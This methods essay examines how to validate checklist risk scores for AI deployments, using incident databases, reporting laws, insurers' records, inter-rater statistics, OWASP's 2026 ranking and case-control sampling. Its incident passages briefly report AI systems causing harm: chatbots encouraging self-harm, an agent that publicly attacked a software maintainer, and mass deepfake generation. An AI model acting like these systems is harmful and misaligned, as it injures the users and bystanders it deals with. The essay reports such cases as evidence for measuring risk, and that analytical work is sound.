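|---|---|---|
| Minor or worse | 37 | 53 |
| Moderate or worse | 18 | 34 |
| Severe | 6 | 22 |

Lowering the threshold from severe to moderate triples the count. If the count also tripled among the 10,000 hypothetical deployments, there would be 60 events instead of 20. The higher base rate alone would raise the positive predictive value from 1.2% to 3.5% (36 of 1,030 flags), although the score would be no better at distinguishing deployments that have events from those that don't.

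Misclassification matters most at the severe end, where there are few true cases. The tracker uses a language model to rate severity, and Mylius's spot-checks suggested its ratings differed from a human's by one or two levels for about 20% of incidents. Suppose 30 of 1,000 incidents are truly severe and the model wrongly rates 2% of the other 970 as severe. That would add about 19 false cases to the 30 real ones. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now says the model's ratings match expert consensus about as well as two experts' ratings match each other, but the study behind this claim has not yet been published.

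### Where incident reports come from

The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar collection of AI incidents and controversies, accept reports of alleged incidents from the public, filter them and publish the results. Wei and Heim describe both as voluntary and crowdsourced. AIAAIC's entries read like news summaries, and *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) treats counts based on them as weaker measurements than counts from software security advisories.

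The MIT tracker takes all its cases from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify them, so agreement between the two doesn't independently confirm that an event happened. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts the number of incidents at about 1,600. In the version Mylius describes, the model summarises each incident and lists its harms, then rates severity in a separate step. It uses only the list of harms for that rating, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes.

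Most of these incidents are also a poor match for a checklist about an organisation's own systems. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reports 1,498 incidents in the tracker's June 2026 data. Malicious actors account for 567 (38%), and failures and limitations of AI systems for 314 (21%).

More seriously, none of these sources lists the deployments in which nothing happened. In the invented example, an incident database could at best contain the 20 deployments with severe events. It would lack the other 9,980, which are needed to calculate the base rate, the specificity and the positive predictive value. A researcher can recover some of the missing information by sampling uneventful deployments for comparison, but must find them elsewhere.

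Leaving out the number of systems in use can reverse a comparison of their risks. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarises a study by the insurance economist Martin Eling, who finds that the rate of physical harm in one incident database is more than twice as high for systems without human oversight as for fully supervised ones. The database contains only incidents and hazards, so these rates are shares of reports, and they don't establish that the autonomy item on a checklist predicts harm. Suppose the database has 100 reports about each kind of system, with physical harm in 20 of the reports about unsupervised systems and 8 of those about supervised ones. If 50,000 unsupervised and 10,000 supervised systems are in use, physical harm affects 0.04% of the unsupervised systems and 0.08% of the supervised ones.

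Many events also go unreported. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. For AI, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) says only that news-based databases capture a fraction of all harms and over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English.

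One entry may also represent one victim or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, both describing individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. The 2025 entries included six individual cases, three safety tests and three broad accounts of many users, and together represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harmful conversations. Entries rose sixfold while the estimated harm rose at least 5,000-fold, and neither figure measures the change in risk per conversation.

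### Why the number of reports rises

According to IT-Online's account of the Allianz report, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's yearly count of incidents rose from 179 in 2023 to 307 in 2024 and then to 453 in 2025. That is a rise of 153% in two years. Mengesha and colleagues point out that such counts combine the amount of use, the harm per use and the chance that someone reports it. In terms of deployments,

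$$\text{reports} = \text{deployments} \times \text{events per deployment} \times \text{share reported}.$$

The next table starts from invented figures that produce 179 reports in 2023 and shows four ways to reach 453 in 2025.

| | Deployments | Deployments with an event | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 179,000 | 1.00% | 10% | 179 |
| 2025, only use grows | 453,000 | 1.00% | 10% | 453 |
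| 2025, only reporting grows | 179,000 | 1.00% | 25.3% | 453 |
| 2025, only risk grows | 179,000 | 2.53% | 10% | 453 |
| 2025, use and reporting grow, risk falls | 716,000 | 0.42% | 15% | 453 |

In the last row, the risk per deployment has fallen by more than half, but the number of reports is the same as in the other rows. The choice of database also affects the count. Eling's four sources of incidents and lawsuits grew by between 29.7% and 62.2% a year, and he warns against treating those rates as estimates of loss.

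Mengesha and colleagues try to estimate exposure and harm separately. If the share of events that are reported stays constant, it doesn't affect the trend. For example, if deployments triple and reports rise 2.53 times, the risk per deployment has fallen by about 16%. They recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Their method could show whether risk is rising, but calculating a base rate would still require knowing the share reported, because the calculation uses the actual number of events.

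### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Applying a severity threshold also requires someone to recognise that a set of facts is an event. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need international attention and applied them to ten documented incidents. The criteria cover whether AI was a cause, whether similar incidents share a root cause, how severe the harm is, and whether it crosses borders or is irreversible.

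| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored hacking with AI help; mass production of sexualised deepfakes; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; propaganda planted in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot with unconfirmed AI involvement; military targeting; a company's alleged failure to report a violent user |

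The criteria worked well for sudden, severe incidents with a clear chain of causes, such as the hacking campaign, but less well for harm that builds up. At its peak, the image generator Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single image might be Level 2 or 3, while millions together reach Level 4 or 5. Assessors escalated the deepfakes and the psychological harm under a criterion that lets them group such cases. Yet neither case reached Level 4 in any one category under the scale's written definitions. Both reached Level 3 in several, and the scale has no rule for combining categories, so the result depended on how the assessors judged the total harm.

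Gomez and colleagues find similar gaps in current law. Most triggers require confirmed harm, even when a developer can see the dangerous act but not its consequences. California's law applies to single incidents and has no rule for adding them up. Some European thresholds, such as an infringement of duties that protect fundamental rights, are hard to translate into anything a developer can measure. Continuous harm has no start date, and a rule that any such harm triggers would be triggered permanently. For example, OpenAI has reported that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

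Ten incidents chosen to cover particular risks can reveal a gap in the criteria, but we cannot use them to estimate how often the criteria miss severe events or raise false alarms. Gomez and colleagues also acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the cases differently.

Their proposed remedy for continuous harm comes from finance, where firms track losses against a baseline and act when they exceed a set tolerance. This approach would suit the refund agent. If the agent normally rejects 1% of valid requests, the retailer could define an event as any month above 3%. An evaluator could then count events, provided the retailer measures the rejection rate in every deployment.

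### What reporting laws will add

Four legal duties could eventually produce better records. In July 2026, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the EU's rules for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

| Duty | Who must report | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
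| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | A few developers of the most advanced models | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A few developers of the most advanced models | 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act is the most promising reporting rule for testing checklist scores, because it covers systems in ordinary use at many organisations. But Mengesha and colleagues note that no one has a mandate to combine or publish the reports, and that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms most people would call serious. An evaluator would need regulators to release the reports, and would also need a count of the high-risk systems in use and their earlier checklist scores.

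The other three reporting duties apply to too few companies to test a score for deployments. The two state laws cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, and neither requires public disclosure. Under SB 53, harm is catastrophic only if more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or property damage exceeds $1 billion. A retailer that lost $1 million through its refund agent would fall far below these thresholds, and it isn't a model developer, so the law wouldn't apply to it anyway. The agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk in Europe either, so this severe event could go unreported under all four duties.

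In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend mandatory reporting for narrowly defined severe events and voluntary reporting for the rest. This would keep costs down, but voluntary reporting would again make it uncertain how many events go unreported. Lower thresholds can still be precise, as in the EU's rules for digital incidents at financial firms. The thresholds Gomez and colleagues list include more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption and a cost above €100,000.

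### Insurers' records

Unlike incident databases, insurers have a list of customers who made no claim. If an insurer asked 10,000 customers to complete a checklist in January and recorded their claims until December, it could fill in all four cells of the table for the invented example.

Few insurers seem close to having such data for AI. Allianz Commercial is tracking claims worth millions of euros, including accidents that claimants blame on defective AI safety systems in vehicles. It concedes that AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers, which is credible partly because saying so doesn't help Allianz sell cover. Allianz also says that confirmed losses are a small share of the total, since insurers may record others as cyber, crime or product liability claims. This is plausible, but nobody can measure the unconfirmed losses from claims that weren't labelled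 as AI-related.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, makes a similar argument. In a report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, it estimates that more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure is in "silent" cover, ordinary policies that don't mention AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) also reports that some in the industry consider such warnings overblown and a way to promote new products. AIUC's figure of about $100 billion in direct damage from an AI catastrophe is for a possible future event, so it can't serve as outcome data.

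*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from RAND, a nonprofit that sells no insurance, counts harms using public incidents and lawsuits instead of insurance claims. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports that 599 (84%) of the 713 generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database involved misinformation or deepfakes, and that 150 (60%) of 249 lawsuits over generative AI concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models. The remaining 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits include the failures a deployment checklist is meant to anticipate. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, notes that companies that only deploy AI rarely appear in the data.

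AI exclusions in insurance policies may keep some losses out of insurers' records. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies across 49 US states by mid-2026. Filing an exclusion only makes it available for use, and RAND has no data on how many insurers use the standard industry exclusions. Where an exclusion applies, a company may never submit a claim, so the insurer could mistake a badly failed deployment for a successful one.

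Specialist AI policies should produce clearer records, because the insurer knows it is covering AI. For now, insurers often price them by simulating how likely a system is to make errors, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Munich Re, a reinsurer, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. Payments capped at that amount could never reach Level 4 on the MIT scale, so an evaluator would also need to know the customer's full loss.

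## Choosing items, setting weights and testing on new systems

The builders of a checklist score choose its items, check that different assessors answer them the same way, set the weights, convert those to points and freeze the score. Most of this work needs no outcome data, but fitting the weights and testing the finished score both do. The 20 severe events among the 10,000 invented deployments are too few to do either well.

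### Items that two people answer the same way

Candidate items can come from past incidents, from the engineers who run the systems, or from existing lists such as Murphy and Matthews's 64 factors. An item is only useful for prediction if the assessor can know the answer on the day of scoring. "Number of customer complaints this year" fails if someone fills it in the following December, because a severe event in the meantime would itself produce complaints. The answers also have to vary between deployments. If every deployment keeps logs, a question about logs cannot separate the risky ones from the rest.

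The wording of each item matters just as much. The refund agent got 1 point out of 3 for weak safeguards because it had full logs but no emergency stop. A second assessor who cares more about emergency stops could reasonably give it 2. A question such as "Can someone on duty stop the agent within five minutes, and did the team test this in the last three months?" leaves less room for opinion.

To find out how much room remains, two assessors score the same deployments without consulting each other. The percentage of matching answers is a poor guide to inter-rater agreement, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will match most of the time whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

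$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of matching answers and $p_e$ is the share expected if each assessor gave the same number of yeses at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Here are two invented yes-or-no items, each scored for 100 deployments.

| Item | Both yes | Only A says yes | Only B says yes | Both no | Matching | Kappa |
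|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay out money unapproved | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 90% | 0.44 |
| Outsiders can write to it | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 |

On the first item, A and B each found ten agents that could pay out money, but they agreed on only five of them. This is a serious problem for a feature that may matter a great deal, and it is easy to miss when overall agreement is 90%. For items scored from 0 to 3, a weighted kappa penalizes a three-point gap more than a one-point gap.

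For total scores, builders use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between deployments:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{deployments}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{deployments}} + \sigma^2_{\text{assessors}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}.$$

The middle term in the denominator accounts for assessors who are consistently harsh or lenient, and some versions of the ICC omit it. If A always gives two points more than B, those versions show perfect agreement. But the refund agent would get 13 from A and 11 from B, so with a cut-off of 13, whether it is flagged would depend on who scored it. A score with a cut-off therefore needs a version of the ICC that includes the middle term.

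Disagreement between assessors weakens prediction because it adds variation unrelated to risk. Charles Spearman showed in 1904 that random error in a measurement multiplies its correlation with anything else by the square root of the measurement's reliability. The next table applies this to the invented example. It assumes that perfectly consistent assessors would catch 12 of the 20 events, that scores follow bell curves, and that the retailer adjusts the cut-off so that 10% of uneventful deployments still get a flag.

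| ICC | Events caught, out of 20 | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 12.0 | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 11.4 | 1.1% |
| 0.7 | 10.0 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.8% |

Averaging two assessors' totals raises the ICC from 0.5 to 0.67, which brings the number of cases caught back up to nearly ten. That is a decent gain for one extra assessor, and it requires no outcome data. A long, detailed standard doesn't guarantee that assessors will agree, since they disagree even over CVSS scores for ordinary software flaws. Assessors who agree can still be wrong, for example if they rely on the same misleading product brochure.

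### Expert, equal and fitted weights

After choosing the items, the builders could ask experts for weights, fit weights to data, or count every item equally. Equal weights have a surprisingly good record. The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared them with regression weights on several old data sets. These are the correlations between prediction and outcome, with the regression weights tested on cases not used to fit them.

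| Outcome predicted | Equal weights | Regression weights |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate students' grades | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.34 | 0.46 |

Equal weights and regression both beat the average human judge in all three data sets. Regression beat equal weights only on the diagnoses, where the sample was 861 patients, much larger than in the other two data sets. On a small sample, regression fits chance patterns as well as real ones, which equal weights can't do because they aren't estimated from the data.

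Dawes's argument holds, however, only if the builders know whether each item raises or lowers the risk, and if the chosen items matter. His predictors were few and well chosen, and none of his outcomes was rare. Suppose that only eight items on a list of 64 affect the risk, all equally, and that the answers are unrelated to one another. The total of all 64 then has a correlation of only $\sqrt{8/64} = 0.35$ with the total of the eight that matter, because the other 56 mostly add noise.

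Equal weights also overcount topics covered by overlapping questions. If a checklist has five questions about data and one about moving money, data gets five times the influence, although nobody chose that ratio. An expert can correct this by adjusting the weights, and can also give a high weight to a danger that has not yet caused an event.

Fitted weights are only useful if there are enough events to estimate them. With 64 items and 20 events, there are only 0.31 events per item. If all 64 items were unrelated to risk and each had the answer "yes" in half of the deployments, there would still be about a 4% chance that the 20 events split 15 to 5 or more unevenly on any one item. Across 64 items, two or three would do so by luck, and each would appear to at least triple the risk or cut it by at least two-thirds.

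### How many events the weights need

For years, researchers followed a rule of ten events per item. It comes largely from *A Simulation Study of the Number of Events per Variable in Logistic Regression Analysis* (Peduzzi, Concato and colleagues, 1996), which used data from a heart trial with 252 deaths and seven predictors and found that estimates became unreliable with fewer than ten deaths per predictor. Under this rule, 64 items require 640 events. At a base rate of 0.2%, that takes 320,000 deployment-years (a deployment-year is one deployment observed for one year).

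The evidence for requiring ten events per variable is weak (van Smeden and colleagues, 2016, *No Rationale for 1 Variable per 10 Events Criterion for Binary Logistic Regression Analysis*). *Minimum Sample Size for Developing a Multivariable Prediction Model* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2019) replaced the rule with a calculation, because the right number depends on how common the outcome is and how well the variables predict it. Strongly predictive variables need fewer events because their effects are easier to distinguish from noise.

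One of their criteria limits overfitting, which is the tendency of fitted weights to exaggerate. They ask for a sample large enough that the weights need shrinking by no more than about 10% to suit new cases. With $p$ weights to estimate, a shrinkage factor $S$ of 0.9 and an expected $R^2$ (a measure of how much the items improve on giving everyone the base rate), the required sample is

$$n = \frac{p}{(S - 1)\,\ln(1 - R^2/S)}.$$

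At a base rate of 0.2%, the version of $R^2$ in this formula cannot exceed about 0.028, even for perfect predictions. Riley and colleagues suggest assuming 15% of the maximum when nobody has a better estimate. For 64 items, the formula gives these results:

| Expected $R^2$, as a share of the maximum | Deployment-years | Events | Events per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 405,000 | 809 | 12.6 |
| 15% | 135,000 | 269 | 4.2 |
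| 30% | 67,000 | 134 | 2.1 |

So ten events per item could be too few, or several times more than necessary. Even in the most favourable row, the number of events required is almost seven times the number in the invented example.

Shortening the list to six items would greatly reduce the data needed to meet this criterion, to about 12,600 deployment-years under the 15% assumption. The builders would then be limited by another criterion, which requires a precise estimate of the overall risk. Riley and colleagues' usual margin of five percentage points is too wide for an event that happens to 0.2% of deployments. A margin of 0.05 percentage points, a quarter of the base rate, would require about 30,700 deployment-years.

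Anyone using the formula must count every weight the builders considered, including those they dropped. A team that tries 64 items on its data and keeps the best six must therefore count all 64. If each item has four possible answers, with one as the baseline and a separate weight for each of the others, there are three weights per item and 192 in total.

### What a penalty can repair

Penalised regression looks like a way out, because it can fit 64 weights to 20 events without breaking down. Ordinary logistic regression chooses the weights $\beta_j$ that make the observed outcomes most probable. The penalised version subtracts a charge for large weights, so it maximises

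$$\ell(\beta) - \lambda \sum_j \beta_j^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, which measures fit, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the charge. This form is ridge regression. The lasso charges for the absolute size of each weight instead and reduces many of them to exactly zero, which shortens the checklist.

The penalty does keep weights finite when every event shares the same item. If all 20 events happened in agents that outsiders can write to, for example, ordinary regression would have no finite solution, because a larger weight for that item would always fit the data better. The penalty also shrinks extreme weights that arise by chance, which on average improves predictions for new cases.

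But the penalty adds no information about AI failures, so it can't correct for events that evaluators missed or questions left off the checklist. The builders also have to choose $\lambda$, usually by fitting the weights on part of the data and checking them on the rest. If they divide 20 events into five groups, each check uses only four events, and a different division can produce a very different $\lambda$. Riley and colleagues (2021) reported this problem in *Penalization and Shrinkage Methods Produced Unreliable Clinical Prediction Models Especially When Sample Size Was Small*. The lasso may also keep "stores customer data" in one sample and "handles sensitive data" in another because the two items overlap.

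With only 20 events, the builders would probably do better to set the relative weights in advance by judgement and use the data to fit just two numbers, the risk at zero points and the rate at which risk rises with each point. This tests the checklist as a whole.

### Votes and incidents in OWASP's ranking

OWASP also combined expert judgment with data in its 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications, which ranks security risks in software built on large language models. Practitioners had decided earlier editions entirely by vote. For this edition, OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and an AI-harm database. Its classifiers could sort 6,639 of them by type of risk, co-founder Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs. The vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026).

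The table combines the ranks listed in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) with published comparisons of the vote and the incident record.

| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Vote compared with incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten on incidents alone |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Both support a high rank |
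| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | The vote drove the rise |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top on incidents |

The experts' views matched the record on two of the most important risks and differed widely from it on two others. It is hard to be more exact because OWASP (2026) announced the list without a rank correlation or any other overall measure of agreement. Invicti calls sensitive information disclosure the one entry with full agreement, while a security executive in OWASP's announcement says agreement is clearest for excessive agency, which means giving a system too much power to act.

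How OWASP combined the two lists is also unclear. A simple weighted average of ranks would give prompt injection at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, which is worse than any risk that ranked third or better on both lists, as sensitive information disclosure probably did. OWASP therefore presumably combined some kind of scores or tiers rather than ranks.

OWASP attributes the low number of recorded prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect". In a passage that Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes, it argues that teams defend so heavily against these attacks that few successful ones reach a public database. This is plausible, but the incident count can't confirm it, because a risk that experts overrate would also produce few incidents. A better test would be whether prompt injection succeeds far more often in poorly defended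 applications than in well-defended ones.

The project leaders justified the small weight for incidents by saying that "one noisy year of data" should not overturn practitioners' judgement. With 6,639 incidents, random noise is probably a minor problem. If 600 of them involved one risk, chance would typically move that count by about 25, or 4%. Bias in which incidents reach a public database is the larger worry, and collecting more incidents in the same way would not reduce it.

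In OWASP's announcement, Wilson describes the exercise as testing the community's expertise against real incidents. That comparison with the past was useful, but once those incidents have influenced the ranking, they can't also be used to test whether it predicts new ones. OWASP could test that by freezing the 2026 list and comparing it with the following year's incidents. It could then compare the same incidents with a list based only on votes and another based only on past incidents.

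Even if the test succeeded, the retailer could not use it to decide how many points to give its refund agent, because OWASP ranks types of risk across the whole industry. Setting the points requires comparing how often agents fail with and without broad permissions, and that comparison has to include deployments where nothing went wrong.

### Sampling the uneventful deployments

Researchers can avoid scoring every deployment by running a case-control study, in which they score all the deployments that had an event and only a sample of the others. The political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng recommended this method for studying wars, which are rare among pairs of countries, in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001). They estimated that it could save up to 99% of the variable costs of collecting data.

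The earlier sample of all 20 eventful deployments and 200 uneventful ones was a small study of this kind. When an item's effect is small, a sample with $k$ uneventful deployments per event retains roughly $k/(k+1)$ of the information in the full data. That is about 50% with one per event and 91% with ten, the ratio in the earlier sample, so scoring the other 9,780 uneventful deployments would add little.

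Such a sample makes severe events look far too common, but the relative weights survive, because the sampling multiplies every deployment's odds by the same amount. Only the intercept, which sets the overall level of risk, is wrong. King and Zeng correct it by subtracting

$$\ln\left[\frac{1-\tau}{\tau} \times \frac{\bar{y}}{1-\bar{y}}\right],$$

where $\tau$ is the true base rate and $\bar{y}$ is the share of events in the sample. Here the bracket is 499 × 0.1 = 49.9. In the sample, the odds of an event after a flag are 12 to 20, or 0.6. Dividing by 49.9 gives odds of 0.012 and the correct probability of 1.2%.

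King and Zeng also correct for logistic regression's tendency to underestimate the probability of an event when events are few. Neither correction adds events, so the researchers still have only 20 for fitting their weights.

The researchers also have to get the true base rate, $\tau$, from another source. If $\tau$ were 0.4%, the probability after a flag would be 2.4%, and if it were 0.1%, the probability would be 0.6%. For AI systems, researchers can't get $\tau$ from an incident database.

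Selection bias is a worse problem, because the formula assumes that a deployment's answers didn't affect its chance of entering the sample. Suppose journalists report 80% of failures in agents that talk to the public and 20% of those in internal tools. In a study based on news reports, public exposure would then appear to multiply the odds of a severe event by four, even if it had no effect. Assessors can also bias the scores if they know which agents failed, so they should score each system from documents written before the event, without knowing whether it failed.

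### From weights to a frozen score

Builders turn fitted weights into whole points by taking the logarithm of each odds ratio, dividing it by a common unit and rounding. For example, if the unit is the logarithm of 1.5, each point multiplies the odds of a severe event by 1.5.

| Item | Fitted odds ratio | Points before rounding | Points | Odds ratio implied by the points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves money | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3 | 3.4 |
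| Outsiders can write to it | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2 | 2.25 |
| No emergency stop | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.5 |

An agent with all three features has 6 points. If the odds of a severe event are 1 to 2,000 at zero points, this agent's odds are 11.4 to 2,000, or a probability of about 0.57%. Without rounding, the probability would be 0.60%. This difference is very small compared with the uncertainty from having 20 events.

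The builders then freeze the score by fixing and dating the wording of each item, the points, the cut-off and the rule for missing answers. Canada's assessment gives unknown answers the lowest score, but a team that can't say what data its agent stores may well be riskier than one that can. Builders could instead record "unknown" as a separate answer and test in a later study whether teams that give it are riskier. If they change an item after seeing the outcomes, they have a new score, and the old results don't count as a test of it.

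### A study that could show a score works

A validation study applies the frozen score to deployments that have no outcomes yet. Assessors score every deployment before the follow-up year begins and give a dated copy of the scores to someone outside the risk team. A separate panel, which does not see the scores, decides which failures were severe, using a threshold and period fixed in advance. Ideally the staff who run the systems don't see the scores either, because a team that learns its system was flagged may add a safeguard and prevent the event. If the organisation can't ethically withhold the scores, the evaluators should at least record what each team did in response.

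They also need a rule for agents that owners withdraw during the year. An agent withdrawn in March has contributed a quarter of a deployment-year. Leaving it out would be a mistake, because owners probably withdraw troublesome agents more often than others.

External validation means testing the unchanged score on systems, organisations or periods that its builders didn't use. Randomly setting aside a fifth of the deployments is a much weaker test. If 300 of them run on the same company's model, the building and test sets will both include some, and a quirk of that model will look like a general rule. Evaluators can avoid this by holding out whole providers. They can also hold out a later year, since a score built on the chatbots of 2024 may do badly on the agents of 2026. Reporting the two tests separately helps show why a score fails. A score that fails only in the later year needs regular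 updating, while one that fails for new providers probably never applied beyond the providers it was built on.

*Sample Size Considerations for the External Validation of a Multivariable Prognostic Model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2016) recommends that external validation studies include at least 100 events, and preferably 200 or more. If severe events occur at a rate of 0.2% per deployment-year, observing 100 of them would take about 50,000 deployment-years. If a score catches 12 of 20 events, its true sensitivity could plausibly be 39–78%. If it catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to 50–69%.

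A company with 500 deployments would expect one severe event a year, so it can't validate a score alone. At that rate, an organisation with 10,000 deployments would need five years to collect 100 events, and by then it would have replaced most of the systems. Fifty organisations with 1,000 deployments each could collect them in one year if they agreed on what counts as a deployment and a severe event.

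The evaluators should also compare the score with a very simple predictor, such as the number of users or the autonomy item alone. The number of users may predict severe events better than expected. An agent with a million users has more chances to fail than one with a hundred, and the same fault does more harm, so it crosses any fixed threshold of harm more easily. A 64-item checklist could appear to predict severe events mainly because heavily used, important systems score higher.

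Suppose the checklist catches 60 of 100 events. Flagging the same number of deployments, but choosing those with the most users, catches 50, including 40 that the checklist also caught. The comparison depends on the 30 events that only one method caught, 20 for the checklist and 10 for the user count. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 10% of the time. Even with 100 events, a lead of ten would be encouraging but not conclusive. Until a larger study settled the question, an organisation might reasonably ask why it should collect 64 answers per system.

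Medical researchers have written standards for reporting and judging studies of prediction models. TRIPOD+AI (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a paper on a prediction model should report, including where the data came from, how the researchers handled missing answers and how they chose the sample size. PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) helps readers judge whether to believe the results. It has 16 questions about how a model was developed and 18 about how it was evaluated, covering the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. Both standards were written for health care, and the "AI" in their names refers to ways of building a predictor, but most of their questions apply to AI deployments with little change. Evaluators would need both, because a paper can report every TRIPOD+AI item and still describe a bad study.

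### A held-out test without harm

Nobody appears to have published a study of this kind for a checklist score of AI deployments. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) has a similar design but measures something else. Its system takes a description of an AI product and finds past incidents that might be relevant to the product's risks. It compares the product with each incident on eight features, such as the type of technology and the field of use, and on how similar their descriptions are.

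Tang and colleagues fitted the weights to ratings from GPT-4o, a language model, which scored 50,000 pairs of products and incidents from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including contextual relevance and whether the application domains matched. They averaged the ratings and trained their model to reproduce the averages. Matching technology types got the largest of the eight weights, 1.18, and matching interaction methods the smallest, 0.49. The weights are precise estimates of relevance as GPT-4o rated it, with standard errors of only about 0.01, which is easy to achieve when a language model can supply thousands of labels for every feature.

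The test has several features a validation study needs. The developers trained the model on products and incidents from May 2023 to October 2024, then applied it unchanged to 150 products from the following twenty months. The new products were noticeably different, with the share of autonomous agents up from 1% to 18%. The simple comparison method ranked incidents only by how similar their text was to the product's description. GPT-4o rated the incident chosen by RiskLens higher for 128 of the 150 products (85.3%), close to the 86.2% in an earlier test on products from the training period.

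This is good evidence that the model keeps matching GPT-4o's judgements of relevance as products change. But GPT-4o also extracted the features, supplied the training labels and judged the results, so any systematic error it makes could affect all three. Tang and colleagues compared 50 of its judgements from the earlier test with one author's, which a second author had verified. They matched in 86% of cases, with a kappa of 0.71. That is respectable agreement about which incident is more relevant, but it doesn't test whether either judge could predict that a product would later hurt someone.

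A second version, with 13 more features suggested by users, won 91.4% of its comparisons. Tang and colleagues had also changed the judging criteria to reflect what those users cared about, so the improvement may come partly from the new criteria. In the user study, one of the 21 participants said that seeing real incidents made a risk rating feel "more defensible". That could help someone who has to explain a decision, but it isn't evidence that the rating was more accurate.

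Testing whether RiskLens predicts harm would require a different outcome measure. Researchers could turn its results into a risk score for each of the 755 newer products, freeze the scores and wait to see which products had severe events. At the invented base rate of 0.2%, they would expect one or two such events in the first year.

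## Measuring discrimination and calibration when events are rare

At the end of a validation study's follow-up year, the evaluators have a score and an outcome for every deployment, so they can measure discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the score ranks deployments that had a severe event above those that didn't. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match the observed event rates. A score can do well on one and badly on the other, and 20 events are too few to measure either precisely.

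### Building the AUC from pairs

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen deployment with an event scores higher than a randomly chosen one without, with ties counting half. Suppose two deployments with severe events scored 14 and 9 points, and five uneventful ones scored 13, 11, 9, 6 and 4. Comparing each deployment in the first group with each in the second gives ten pairs. The deployment with 14 points scores higher than all five uneventful ones, which counts as 5. The one with 9 points scores higher than two and ties with one, which counts as 2.5. The AUC is therefore 7.5/10, or 0.75. A random ranking would average 0.5, and a perfect one would reach 1.

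Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* that this share of correctly ranked pairs equals the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off.

The 10,000 invented deployments make 20 × 9,980 = 199,600 pairs. If the evaluators know only which deployments got a flag, 83,832 of the pairs are ties and the AUC is 0.75. Suppose the full point totals, which break many of those ties, raise the AUC to 0.80.

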